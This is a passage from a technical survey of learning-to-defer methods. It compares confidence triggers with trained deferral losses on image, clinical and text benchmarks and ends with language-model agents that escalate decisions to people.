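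Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and close to chance on the other five. The estimated probability that the expert was right exceeded 1 for 39.4% of test images. Capping those estimates at 1 left an expected calibration error of 7.6%. Treating $q_\perp$ itself as the expert's accuracy gave calibration errors above 37% in two other simulations.

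Their alternative, the one-versus-all loss, replaces the single choice among $K+1$ options with $K+1$ separate yes-or-no questions. Each score $g$ becomes its own probability, $u = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, and with the usual logistic loss the total is

$$L_{\text{OvA}} = -\log u_y - \sum_{k\neq y}\log(1-u_k) - \begin{cases}\log u_\perp & \text{if the person is right}\\ \log(1-u_\perp) & \text{if the person is wrong}\end{cases}$$

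Here $u_\perp$ estimates the person's accuracy directly and always lies between 0 and 1. With outputs of 0.7 for the correct answer, 0.3 for the wrong one and 0.9 for the doctor, the loss is 0.82 if the doctor is right and 3.02 if not. In the CIFAR-10 test, the calibration error fell to 3.0%. The drawback is that the probabilities of the possible answers no longer have to add up to one.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the impossible estimates to symmetry, meaning that the loss treats "defer" exactly like another class. They proved that other symmetric losses have the same defect even without softmax. The possible answers compete with each other, so their probabilities should add up to one, but the doctor's accuracy is a separate quantity. Their asymmetric softmax therefore calculates the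 two differently:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{g_j}} \qquad u_\perp = \frac{e^{g_\perp}}{e^{g_\perp} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{g_j} - \max_j e^{g_j}}$$

Leaving the largest class term out of the second denominator ensures that the option with the highest score also gets the highest estimate. In the specialist example, the exponentials for "specialist", the other class and deferral are in the ratio 5 : 2 : 3. The asymmetric version gives "specialist" a probability of 5/7, or 0.71, and estimates the doctor's accuracy at 3/(3+2), or 0.60, so the model handles the case itself.

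Cao and colleagues also tested the losses on recorded human answers to the distorted photographs from the complementarity research. The estimates of human accuracy had a calibration error of 22.9% with the original softmax loss, 11.6% with one-versus-all and 8.1% with the asymmetric softmax. With an average error of 8 points, many cases could still go to the wrong party when the model and the human are about equally accurate. A clinic should check these estimates against doctors' answers on held-out cases, as it would a trigger's confidence.

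### What a trigger cannot do

Training the model and the deferrer together can change what the model learns. The model can be less accurate on cases that the person handles well and use its limited capacity on the rest. A trigger is applied after the model is trained, so it only affects which cases are handed over.

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can draw only one straight boundary. The expert is perfect on the larger group, whose classes no straight line can separate well. A classifier trained on its own is likely to fit neither group, because its line is a compromise between them. Joint training can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the line to the smaller one.

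A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 photographs, 600 of type A and 400 of type B. The doctor is right on 98% of type A and 70% of type B. A small network trained alone is right on 85% of type A and 75% of type B. Trained jointly, it is right on only 50% of type A but 95% of type B.

| Who decides | Correct with network trained alone | Correct with network trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor takes type A, network takes type B | 888 | 968 |
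| Network decides everything | 810 | 680 |

If the network is trained alone, a confidence trigger would defer type B and get only 790 right, while a good post-hoc rule would get 888 right. Getting 968 right requires a different network.

The softmax loss of Mozannar and Sontag only partly permits such neglect, because its first term penalises the model for missing the correct answer even on cases it defers. They suggest giving that term less weight when the person is right, at the cost of the loss's theoretical guarantee. The loss that Mozannar and colleagues proposed in 2023 removes the conflict by adding the two probabilities inside one logarithm:

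$$L_{\text{RS}} = -2\log\bigl(q_y + \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,q_\perp\bigr)$$

If the person is right, either answering correctly or deferring is enough to reduce this loss. Suppose the network has learned to defer a photograph and gives "defer" 0.98 and each possible answer 0.01. If the doctor is right, the new loss is 0.02, compared with 4.63 for the earlier softmax loss. If the doctor is wrong, the new loss is 9.21, which strongly pushes the network to learn the answer itself.

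### When joint training pays, and what it costs

The benefit depends on how limited the model is. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, compared joint training with staged training, which fits the most accurate classifier first and the best deferral rule for it afterwards. They measured a model's flexibility by its VC dimension, $d$, the largest number of cases for which it can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Their result concerns the extra error from staged training, for the least favourable data and expert but the best-suited types of classifier and rule:

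$$\frac{1}{d_{\text{classifier}}+1} \;\le\; \text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{d_{\text{rule}}}{d_{\text{classifier}}}$$

A classifier that separates points on a plane with a straight line has a VC dimension of 3, so for some combination of data and expert, staged training will be at least 25 percentage points worse than joint training. If the classifier has a VC dimension of 1,000 and the deferral rule has a VC dimension of 10, the worst-case gap is between about 0.1 and 1 point.

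These are worst cases, and they assume that training finds the best solution. But in an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, the advantage of joint training also shrank as the classifier grew. Charusaie and colleagues point out that a large model may still need to defer, but it may not need information about the person while it is learning to classify. Joint training may therefore have only a small advantage for a large pretrained network.

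A jointly trained network can make many more errors when the person is unavailable. Cao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on 60 of the 100 categories. A network trained with the original softmax loss deferred about 60% of images, and the combined error rate was 18.7%. When the expert could take only 10% of images, the combined error rate rose to 59.4%. To produce that increase, the network must have misclassified at least four in five of the images it had to take back.

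The neglect brought little benefit in this test. With the asymmetric softmax, the network deferred only 15% of images and had almost the same combined error rate, 19.3%. Limiting the expert to 10% of images raised the error rate only to 22.9%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest another remedy, mixing their loss with an ordinary classification loss on every case. The designer can then choose how accurate the model should be when the doctor is unavailable. The mixed loss no longer has the original's theoretical guarantee, so they set the final deferral threshold on held-out data.

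### What consistency guarantees

Papers on these losses emphasize consistency. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) calls a surrogate loss consistent if, as the loss approaches its minimum, the error rate of the model and person together approaches that of the best possible decision rule. The softmax, one-versus-all and asymmetric losses are all consistent.

However, "lowest possible" means lowest among all functions that could exist. The softmax loss leads to the right decisions if the network can output the balanced probabilities for every photograph. A small network can't do that, so its outputs have to be a compromise, and the compromise with the lowest surrogate loss may make many more errors than another available to the same network.

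Mozannar and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data for which two straight boundaries would give zero error. None of the earlier methods they tested, including the consistent ones, came close to that, but their exact solver and their new loss both did. The new loss has a different property, called realizable consistency. If the chosen type of model contains a classifier and a rule that together make no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair.

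Realizable consistency is a limited guarantee too, because real data rarely allow zero errors. The weighted-average loss from Madras and colleagues also has this guarantee, yet Mozannar and Sontag found that it did worse than simple baselines. Both kinds of consistency describe the minimum of a loss, which training may never reach.

A more informative result would say how much error remains when training stops short. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, prove bounds of this kind for particular types of model. For one expert and the softmax loss, if the type of model can reach the lowest surrogate loss that any function could, the bound is

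$$\text{excess error} \le 2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\text{excess surrogate loss}}$$

A trained deferrer whose surrogate loss is within 0.01 of the lowest is guaranteed only an error rate within 28 percentage points of the best, or within 2.8 points if its loss is within 0.0001. The actual error rate may be much closer to the best, but a designer would have to measure it.

Mozannar and colleagues did not know whether one loss could have both kinds of consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that a family of losses from their 2024 work has both.

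### Two-stage training for a finished model

A clinic that buys its model can't train it jointly with anything. In two-stage training, the model is fixed and only the deferral rule learns. The 2025 paper by Mao and colleagues treats the finished model as one expert and the person as another. Let $d$ be the rule's score for the person minus its score for the model. One version of their loss is

$$\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\log(1+e^{-d}) + \mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\log(1+e^{d})$$

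Each mistake by the model raises $d$, and each mistake by the person lowers it. Cases that both get right don't change it. If the model is wrong on 20% of similar photographs and the doctor on 5%, the loss is lowest when $e^d$ equals 0.20/0.05, or 4. That makes $d$ positive, so the rule defers to the doctor.

The score depends on the ratio of the model's error rate to the doctor's, so it can be a poor guide to which cases to defer first when the doctor's time is short. Error rates of 20% and 5% give the same ratio as 2% and 0.5%, but deferring 100 photographs prevents 15 errors on average in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The post-hoc rule that predicts the difference between the error rates would rank the two groups correctly. A designer can add a handover penalty to the person's term in the training loss, but would have to retrain the rule whenever that penalty changed.

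Mao and colleagues prove both kinds of consistency for a model and one person. With more experts, their proof of realizable consistency assumes that at most one expert is right on any given case. Competent doctors who often agree on the correct answer would violate this assumption.

### More than one expert

Adding experts can make a trained deferrer worse. The usual extension of the softmax loss gives each expert a "defer" output and adds a term for every expert who was right. The balanced outputs are then all divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. In the earlier example, with one doctor who is right 90% of the time, the two possible answers get 0.37 and 0.16. With ten such doctors, they get 0.07 and 0.03. The order is still correct, but the gap between the answers shrinks from 0.21 to 0.04, which makes it harder for the network to learn which one is right.

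In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested simulated dog experts on ImageNet, each strongest on five breeds. As they added experts, the accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell, although a larger pool can never make the best possible rule worse. Their solution rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right on each case.

According to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, that makes training lower the scores of all the other experts who were right, so an expert favoured early can keep a rare specialist from being chosen. The paper gives the possible answers one softmax and each expert a separate yes-or-no output, with no shared denominator. Its classification term applies the ordinary loss to every case, so the model learns to answer even where an expert is better. This helps when an expert is absent,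 but it gives up most of the advantage joint training can gain by deliberately neglecting cases that experts handle better. When the classifier and the deferral rule shared no layers, accuracy differed by less than 0.001 between training them together and training them one after the other.

Much of the evidence for these problems comes from simulated experts. When the same paper used crowd workers' recorded answers on CIFAR-10H, the six losses it compared had combined accuracies within two percentage points of each other.

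### The records that training needs

Every method in this section learns from cases that record the input, the correct answer and the person's answer. The two answers must come from different sources. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the correct answer from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the person's answer from a radiologist outside that group. If a clinic used one doctor's grades for both, that doctor would never appear to be wrong, and the rule would learn to defer every case.

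The records don't have to include all the information the person used. A doctor may have read the patient's history while the model received only the X-ray. The rule can still learn that the doctor does well on certain X-rays, but it can't identify which patients had a revealing history.

Joint training in its basic form can use only cases that the person has answered. Staged training can fit the classifier on every case with a known correct answer, and it needs the person's answers only to train the deferral rule. Charusaie and colleagues found that staged training did better than joint training when the person had answered only a small share of the cases.

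They also propose an algorithm that needs fewer answers from the person. It starts with many candidate descriptions of where the person goes wrong, asks the person about cases where the candidates differ, discards the candidates that turn out to be mistaken, and repeats. It then uses a surviving description to predict whether the person would be right on each of the other cases. In theory, cutting the target error from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the number of answers needed, whereas with randomly chosen cases it can multiply that number by more than a hundred. The proof assumes that the person's mistakes are perfectly predictable from the case, so it would not apply to a doctor who has momentary lapses.

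## Direct comparisons of triggers and trained deferrers

In theory, a trained deferrer beats a trigger when the person's accuracy varies in ways that the model's confidence doesn't reflect. Several studies have compared the two, and their results depend heavily on whether the "person" is a simulation, a set of recorded human answers, or another model.

### Seven methods on twelve tasks

Mozannar and colleagues compared their 2023 loss function with six other methods on twelve tasks. They randomly split each dataset into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and repeated this five times. One of the six methods was a plain trigger, which deferred to the person when the classifier's top probability fell below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the classifier and person the highest combined accuracy on the validation cases, so the trigger also used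 some of the person's answers, but only to set that one number.

Another method, the post-hoc rule, compares the classifier's confidence with a second network's prediction of whether the person will be right. The other five, including the new loss, used the person's answers while training the classifier.

| Task | Person | Trigger | Comparing two estimates | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
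| Artificial data, zero error possible | Simulated | 88.2% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Artificial data, some error unavoidable | Simulated | 79.7% | 83.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | Simulated | 74.7% | 62.1% | 79.5% |
| Predicting reoffending | Recorded | 67.8% | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10H pictures | Recorded | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | Recorded | 92.6% | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| Distorted photographs, lightest | Recorded | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
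| Distorted photographs, second | Recorded | 87.5% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Distorted photographs, third | Recorded | 80.9% | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| Distorted photographs, heaviest | Recorded | 75.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| Collapsed lung on X-rays | Recorded | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Clouded lung on X-rays | Recorded | 89.9% | 90.5% | 91.3% |

The trigger scored 4.8 to 11.0 percentage points below the best trained method with simulated people, but at most 1.4 points below it with recorded human answers. It had the highest score of all seven methods on hate speech and on three of the four sets of distorted photographs from the complementarity research. The last column overstates how well the trained methods do, because it reports whichever of the five scored best on the test.

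The simulated person on CIFAR-10 labeled five categories perfectly and guessed at random on the other five. Low model confidence doesn't indicate which group a picture belongs to, so the trigger sent the person many pictures they could only guess at.

The X-ray results are weak evidence of how well any method chooses which cases to defer. Four methods scored exactly 97.8% on collapsed lungs, which would happen if they all sent every X-ray to the radiologist. On two other lung conditions, no method did better than the radiologist alone.

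### Is comparing two estimates the better first tool?

Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the comparison of the two estimates first because they say it outperforms the plain trigger. Their table only weakly supports this advice, because the trigger scored higher on seven of the twelve tasks. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10 with the simulated person, where the trigger led by 12.6 points. This is odd, because a person with such a sharp division between strong and weak categories should be easy to predict.

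Poor calibration is a likely cause. The rule compares two raw probabilities and has no threshold to adjust, so it defers too few cases if the classifier is overconfident. The trigger can still work with an overconfident classifier because the researchers tuned its threshold on validation cases.

A later study supports this explanation. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) ran the trigger and six trained methods on five datasets. They set each method's threshold so that all of them deferred about the same share of cases. The table gives combined accuracy on four of the datasets at a deferral rate of 20%.

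| Dataset | Person alone | Trigger's model alone | Trigger | Comparing two estimates | Best trained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 77.2% | 64.0% | 70.9% | 72.0% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10H pictures | 95.8% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Galaxy photographs | 74.3% | 83.9% | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Hate speech | 90.8% | 87.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 92.3% |

Once both rules had a threshold, comparing the two estimates did at least as well as the trigger on all four datasets, but the gains on recorded answers were tiny. On CIFAR-10H, 0.1 points is two pictures out of 2,000. A designer who tries comparing the estimates should tune that rule's threshold too, or first correct both estimates on held-out cases.

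A person much less accurate than the model can still help. On the galaxy photographs, the volunteers were about ten points less accurate than the model, but giving them the 20% on which it was least confident raised combined accuracy by 1.5 points.

### How much a one-point lead means

Many of the differences in the twelve-task benchmark are too small to rank the methods. Each test set had 240 images, a fifth of the 1,200 distorted photographs at each strength, so one percentage point is two or three images. If a method's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 240 images has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Averaging five splits reduces this to 1.2 points at best, because the splits draw on the same 1,200 photographs.

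Comparing methods on the same images is somewhat more precise than that, because a hard set of images lowers every score. The trigger's lead of 0.3 points at the second strength and 0.1 at the heaviest could still easily be chance. The results support the claim that the trained methods had no clear advantage there, but don't show that the trigger is better.

Some of the gaps at the heaviest distortion are larger. The trigger scored 75.6%, compared with 73.2% for the one-versus-all loss, 70.7% for the original softmax loss and 60.4% for the weighted average. The researchers adjusted only the last layer of the network, and each method had only 840 training images for 16 classes, which may have been too few to also learn when to defer.

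The 2023 loss almost matched the trigger at that strength, with 75.5%. Its designers had mixed it with an ordinary classification loss and tuned the mixture on validation cases. They report that the mixture behaves like a plain trigger when the deferral part has little weight, so the results may be close partly because tuning made the trained method behave much like a trigger.

### What the handover changed

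A hospital can't tell from combined accuracy how much difference each handover made. Palomba and colleagues treat deferral like a medical treatment and ask what would have happened to the same cases without it. If the system records the model's answer even on deferred cases, the effect of deferral can be calculated as the person's accuracy on those cases minus the model's.

The gain in combined accuracy is that effect multiplied by the deferral rate:

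$$\text{combined accuracy} - \text{model's accuracy} = \frac{n_d}{n} \times \text{effect on deferred cases}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases and $n_d$ is the number deferred. For the 1,000 invented photographs, deferring the 100 least certain has an average effect of 25 points on the deferred cases and raises combined accuracy by 2.5 points. Deferring 200 has a smaller average effect, 18.5 points, but raises combined accuracy by 3.7 points.

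This breakdown also helps to explain the largest gap in the table above. On the artificial data, the asymmetric softmax method scored 77.1% and the trigger 70.9%, a gap of 6.2 points. The method's classifier was already more accurate before any deferral, at 68.9% compared with 64.0%, which accounts for 4.9 of those points. Deferral raised accuracy on the deferred cases by 39.6 points for the trained method and 34.0 for the trigger, but at a deferral rate of 20% this difference adds only 1.1 points to the gap. Most of the trained method's lead at that rate therefore came from its better classifier, and much less from its better choice of cases.

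On the galaxy photographs, the best method's effect was 6.8 points at a deferral rate of 20% and 9.6 points at 10%. Neither effect was statistically significant, so Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation there. Their standard for significance was very strict because they corrected for 665 tests. The 6.8-point estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 13 points, and deferral may still improve on full automation.

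They also measured the effect separately for men and women on chest X-rays. It reached 26.2 points for men at a deferral rate of 20%, while for women it was positive but smaller, and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers infer that deferral benefits men but not women, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because only about 176 of the 880 test X-rays were deferred at that rate and they did not report a test of the difference between the groups. The result is still a good reason for a hospital to check each group separately, since the combined accuracy would not show a difference between them.

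When the model's answers on deferred cases are missing, a hospital can't compare the model with the doctor on those cases. Palomba and colleagues suggest a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just below and just above the confidence threshold. If the threshold is 80%, a photograph at 79.9% confidence goes to the doctor and one at 80.1% stays with the model. The two cases are nearly alike except for who decides, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold estimates the effect of deferring cases near it.

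A positive jump means the system should defer more cases, and a negative jump means fewer. On the artificial data, the best method's estimate was clearly negative at deferral rates of 70% and above and clearly positive at 40% and below. Between those rates, where combined accuracy peaked, it was indistinguishable from zero. On the real datasets, most estimates were too noisy to use because few cases fell near the threshold. The method also assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold, which would be false if doctors put extra effort into cases they knew the model had deferred.

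### Doing without most of the expert labels

The main practical drawback of a trained deferrer is that it needs a record of human answers to learn from. Bary and colleagues tested how well a simpler method works with fewer human answers. Their system uses the conformal trigger described earlier, then picks one of several experts using a small confusion table for each, which records how often that expert gives each answer for each true category.

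Suppose the set of possible labels for a blurred picture contains "cat" and "dog". The system compares experts using only past pictures where the correct label and the expert's answer were each one of those two. If one expert was right on 17 of 20 such pictures and another on 19 of 20, the system sends the blurred picture to the second expert, even if the first is more accurate overall.

The researchers call the system training-free, but it uses data about people. On CIFAR-10H, it needed 800 answers from each expert for the confusion tables and 700 more to choose the miss rate. The table compares the system with the best trained method, averaged over three networks. HAM10000 is a set of skin photographs in seven categories.

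| | CIFAR-10H accuracy | CIFAR-10H deferred | HAM10000 accuracy | HAM10000 deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.1% | 0% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Best trained method | 99.6% | 100% | 89.8% | 11% |
| Conformal sets and confusion tables | 99.3% | 58% | 90.1% | 36% |
| Labels per expert, trained method | 50,000 | | 8,000 | |
| Labels per expert, conformal method | 1,500 | | 840 | |

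On CIFAR-10H, the conformal method used 3% of the expert labels and came within 0.29 points of the best trained method's accuracy. The trained method deferred every picture, so it learned which expert to ask but never used the model's own answer. It handed over 42 more pictures per 100 than the conformal method and prevented about 0.3 more errors. That is roughly 140 extra handovers for each error prevented, which few organisations would accept.

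The comparison reverses on the skin photographs. The conformal method was slightly more accurate on average but deferred about three times as many cases, or around 80 extra deferrals for each additional correct answer. Bary and colleagues attribute the trained method's lower deferral rate to 50 further rounds of training for its classifier, which made the classifier 3.8 to 4.9 points more accurate on its own. The conformal system kept the original classifier, so this test doesn't compare the deferral rules alone.

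To find out when trained methods outperform the conformal method, the researchers trained one on 2,000 to 50,000 labels per expert from CIFAR-10H. It needed 11,407 to 17,678 labels to beat the conformal method reliably when it started from a finished classifier, and 17,196 to 25,879 when it started from scratch. The paper's headline saving of up to 91.3% compares 1,500 labels with the 17,196 needed from scratch. Compared with the 11,407 needed by the stronger version, which starts from a finished classifier, the saving is about 87%.

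The expert data in these tests favour the simpler method. All nine dermatologists were simulated, with accuracies ranging from 14% (random guessing among seven categories) to 80%. For CIFAR-10H, real people labelled the test pictures, but the researchers generated the answers for the training pictures from confusion tables. In those generated answers, a person's chance of error depends only on the picture's category, so a trained deferrer couldn't learn that someone struggles with, say, dark photographs of cats.

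The study also doesn't include a plain confidence threshold as a baseline. A clinic with one doctor doesn't need to choose between experts, so the conformal trigger is the only part of the method it could use. These results don't show how well that trigger works alone.

### When another model takes the case

Two 2026 studies include an untrained confidence baseline, but both send the deferred cases to another model.

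Soen and colleagues tested post-hoc rules on pairs of image networks. Their own method trains a small network to produce a score $s$ for each case by minimising, in one version,

$$E\bigl[e^{-\ell_{\text{model}}/\gamma}\,(s-1)^2 + e^{-\ell_{\text{expert}}/\gamma}\,(s+1)^2\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's or expert's loss on the case, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the loss counts. For example, when $\gamma$ is 0.5, a right answer with a loss of 0 gets a weight of 1, and a wrong answer with a loss of 1 gets about 0.14. The best score is then 0.76 if only the model is right, −0.76 if only the expert is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The system defers the cases with the lowest scores, so changing the deferral rate doesn't require retraining.

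The researchers repeated each experiment 11 times with clean data and with three kinds of corruption. They randomised the labels of ten classes, made most classes rare, or gave the expert only a fifth of the training images outside its speciality. The trigger matched the trained rules on clean data, but the researchers' own method consistently beat the trigger on corrupted data.

Both the trigger and one of the trained rules, a two-stage loss, did extremely badly with the skin specialist. On tissue images, the two-stage loss worked well up to a deferral rate of about 30% and then fell well behind.

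In *L2D-Clinical*, Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) classified medical text with small specialised models that could defer cases to GPT-5-nano, a general language model. One task was to find sentences that report a harmful drug reaction. The other was to decide from hospital discharge notes whether a treatment had worked, caused harm or done neither. The scores are F1, with the share of cases deferred in brackets.

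| Method | Drug reactions | Treatment outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised model alone | 0.911 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 0.765 | 0.967 |
| Trigger at 95% confidence | 0.921 (2.2%) | 0.971 (26.2%) |
| Learned rule | 0.928 (7.0%) | 0.980 (16.8%) |

On drug reactions, the learned rule improved on the trigger by 0.007. Its accuracy was 95.8% compared with the trigger's 95.4%, a difference of two sentences out of 500. The researchers say that differences below 0.01 may not be significant, and both of the learned rule's leads are smaller than that. They tried five thresholds for the trigger and reported that the highest, 95%, was the best. At that threshold, the trigger deferred less than a third as many sentences as the learned rule, so a threshold of 98% or 99% might have closed the gap.

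The treatment results are more favourable to the learned rule, which scored higher while deferring about 47 of 279 cases instead of 73. However, the answers counted as correct came from two other language models, and the researchers dropped the 16% of cases on which those models disagreed. This probably removed many ambiguous notes, and it may favour a language model as the recipient of deferred cases.

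The study's error counts are also hard to reconcile. An accuracy of 95.8% on 500 sentences means 21 errors, but the researchers' analysis of the remaining errors lists 36.

The learned rule resembles a trigger. It is a logistic regression that predicts whether the specialised model is wrong, using signals such as entropy, confidence, text length and certain keywords. Its training target doesn't include GPT-5-nano's answers, which affect only the choice of threshold. The small gain therefore comes from detecting the specialised model's errors better, and the study doesn't test whether learning about the recipient would help.

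Entropy had the largest weight in the rule on both tasks, but that doesn't make it the best single signal. Entropy, margin and confidence all rank yes-or-no cases, such as the drug reactions, in the same order, so the regression can divide the weight among them in many ways with almost the same result.

### Why the results differ

Much of this pattern depends on how uneven and predictable the person's errors are, how many of the person's answers are available, and whether the designer can retrain the model.

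Trained deferrers seem to have an advantage when the recipient's errors are **uneven and predictable**. The trigger clearly lost when the recipient was perfect on some categories and guessed on others, and when a network had seen few examples outside its speciality. It did about as well as trained deferrers on the recorded human answers and with generalist networks. But uneven errors don't guarantee that a trained rule will do better. Comparing two estimates did worse than the trigger on CIFAR-10 with an expert whose accuracy varied sharply by category, and the two-stage loss failed with the skin specialist.

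The recorded answers may also make a person's accuracy look more uniform across cases than it is, because they combine many people. In the hate speech data, the human answer for each message comes from one of several annotators, chosen at random, and the answers to the distorted photographs came from 145 people. One annotator may be poor at sarcasm and another at slang, but pooling their answers hides both weaknesses. A single doctor who receives all of a clinic's deferred cases could be more predictable than these pools of people, which would give a trained deferrer more to learn.

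The number of labels helps to explain why several trained methods did poorly with 840 heavily distorted photographs, and why one needed more than 11,000 labels per expert to overtake the conformal method. But more labels help only if the errors follow a pattern that the deferrer can learn. The hate speech task had about 17,500 training messages with human answers, and the trigger still had the highest score in the twelve-task benchmark.

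The number of expert answers needed also depends on how complicated the expert's pattern of errors is. The conformal method's confusion tables for the simulated dermatologists used only 20 answers per skin category from each expert. If a doctor's errors depend on a combination of the camera, the patient's age and the type of disease, a table based on so few answers would miss most of the pattern.

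Evidence on retraining is harder to interpret because the tasks where joint training won by the widest margins used both simulated people and small models. These were linear models or a three-layer network, which can gain the most from neglecting cases that the person handles well. Most of the tasks with recorded human answers used large pretrained networks. Predicting reoffending is a partial check because it combined a linear model with recorded human answers. The best trained method beat the trigger by only 0.4 points on that task, which suggests that the simulated people mattered more than the small models, but a lead that size is only about one case in a test split of about 200.

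A designer doesn't always need to retrain the model to benefit from a specialist. Soen and colleagues left the first network unchanged in all their tests and still found large differences between the trigger and the better post-hoc rules. Training everything together from scratch can even give worse results. On the skin photographs, the best trained method averaged 85.1% this way, compared with 89.8% when it started from an already trained classifier.

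## Language-model agents that decide whether to escalate

Every comparison so far has dealt with single cases, such as one photograph or one exam question. A language-model agent works through a task in many steps, using software tools. For example, an agent arranging follow-up care for a clinic might read the doctor's report, look up the patient, pick a specialist, write a letter and send it. At each step it can carry on or pass the decision to a member of staff. Research on agents usually calls passing the decision to a person escalation.

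### What changes over many steps

The agent could write countless different letters, so a designer has to use one of the signals for free text, such as perplexity, or make the agent choose from a short list of actions.

Small chances of error also add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of a mistake that no later step corrects, the task succeeds only 67% of the time. Real steps are rarely independent, so multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose two steps depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence in each is calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the agent actually succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

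In simulated household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that steps tended to succeed or fail together, so multiplying the steps' average success rates understated the agent's reliability. Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can still overstate its reliability, because each one may be too high. In their tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number.

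Timing matters too. The value of a handover depends on what a person can still change, which Lin and colleagues express as

$$A(h_t) = E[U \mid \text{hand over now}, h_t] - E[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t]$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, and $U$ is the value of the final result. This is the person's relative advantage again, but it now changes from step to step.

Suppose sending a letter to the wrong patient causes a loss of 10, and handing over to staff causes a loss of 1. Just before an agent sends the letter, there is a 30% chance that the address is wrong. A member of staff who always spots the error would reduce the expected loss by 3, so the handover is worthwhile. After the letter is sent, a puzzled reply raises the chance of an error to 60%, but staff can now undo only a tenth of the harm. A handover would then reduce the expected loss by 0.6, which is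 less than the loss it causes. A trigger set at a 50% chance of error would therefore cause a handover only after the letter was sent, when it was no longer worthwhile.

The model may also make the decision itself, by writing a request for someone to check its work. In that case no designer has set the threshold for escalating, and researchers can find it only by observing when the model makes such requests.

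### Robots that ask which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced conformal help requests. In its example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave without saying that they mean the plastic one. A language model plans the robot's next step. The researchers turn the planning into a multiple-choice question, which gives a fixed list of answers with a probability for each. The conformal trigger described earlier then determines whether the robot acts or asks the person.

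The user chooses a success rate, and the method is designed to reach it with as little human help as possible. It assumes the third premise, that the person is right. This assumption is reasonable when the question is which bowl the person meant, but less so when a doctor has to make a difficult diagnosis.

Piatrashyn and colleagues object that the method has to score every possible action, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. Guarantees for separate steps also weaken over a long task. If a designer allows a 1% miss rate at each of 20 steps and knows nothing about how the misses are related, the guarantees only limit the miss rate for the whole task to 20%.

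### Entropy and look-alike puzzle pieces

An uncertainty signal can tell a model when to ask a person for clarification only if it rises when the instruction is unclear. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this with a puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. A person who could see the target pattern described each piece, and a model had to pick that piece from a set of 24. The researchers separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be the right one and calculated the entropy of those probabilities.

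The entropy predicted wrong placements only weakly, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.66 for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A rule that flagged every placement with above-median entropy would catch 57% to 68% of the wrong ones but also flag 41% to 48% of the right ones.

As the descriptions in the instructions went from very detailed to vague, errors rose from 0% to 77% and entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats. But when the researchers added pieces that resembled the target, errors rose from 19% to 50% while entropy barely changed. The model often shifted its main guess to one of the look-alikes instead of spreading its probability over all of them. An entropy trigger would therefore miss many of these mistakes.

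The models also rarely asked for help. When they saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were at least partly well placed, since it asked on 22.3% of the turns where the model in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece, compared with 11.1% of those where it had chosen correctly.

In another experiment, 210 people judged recorded placements. Those who saw only the model's ordinary messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements. The researchers also tested messages that described the chosen piece precisely and, using the answer key, expressed doubt about roughly half of the wrong placements. With these changes, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones. People did not make better decisions when the model's own entropy determined where the doubt appeared. However, the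 model's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.5 on the turns in this experiment, so the experiment tested an uninformative signal. A signal with an AUROC of 0.65 might have helped.

### Handing over single steps

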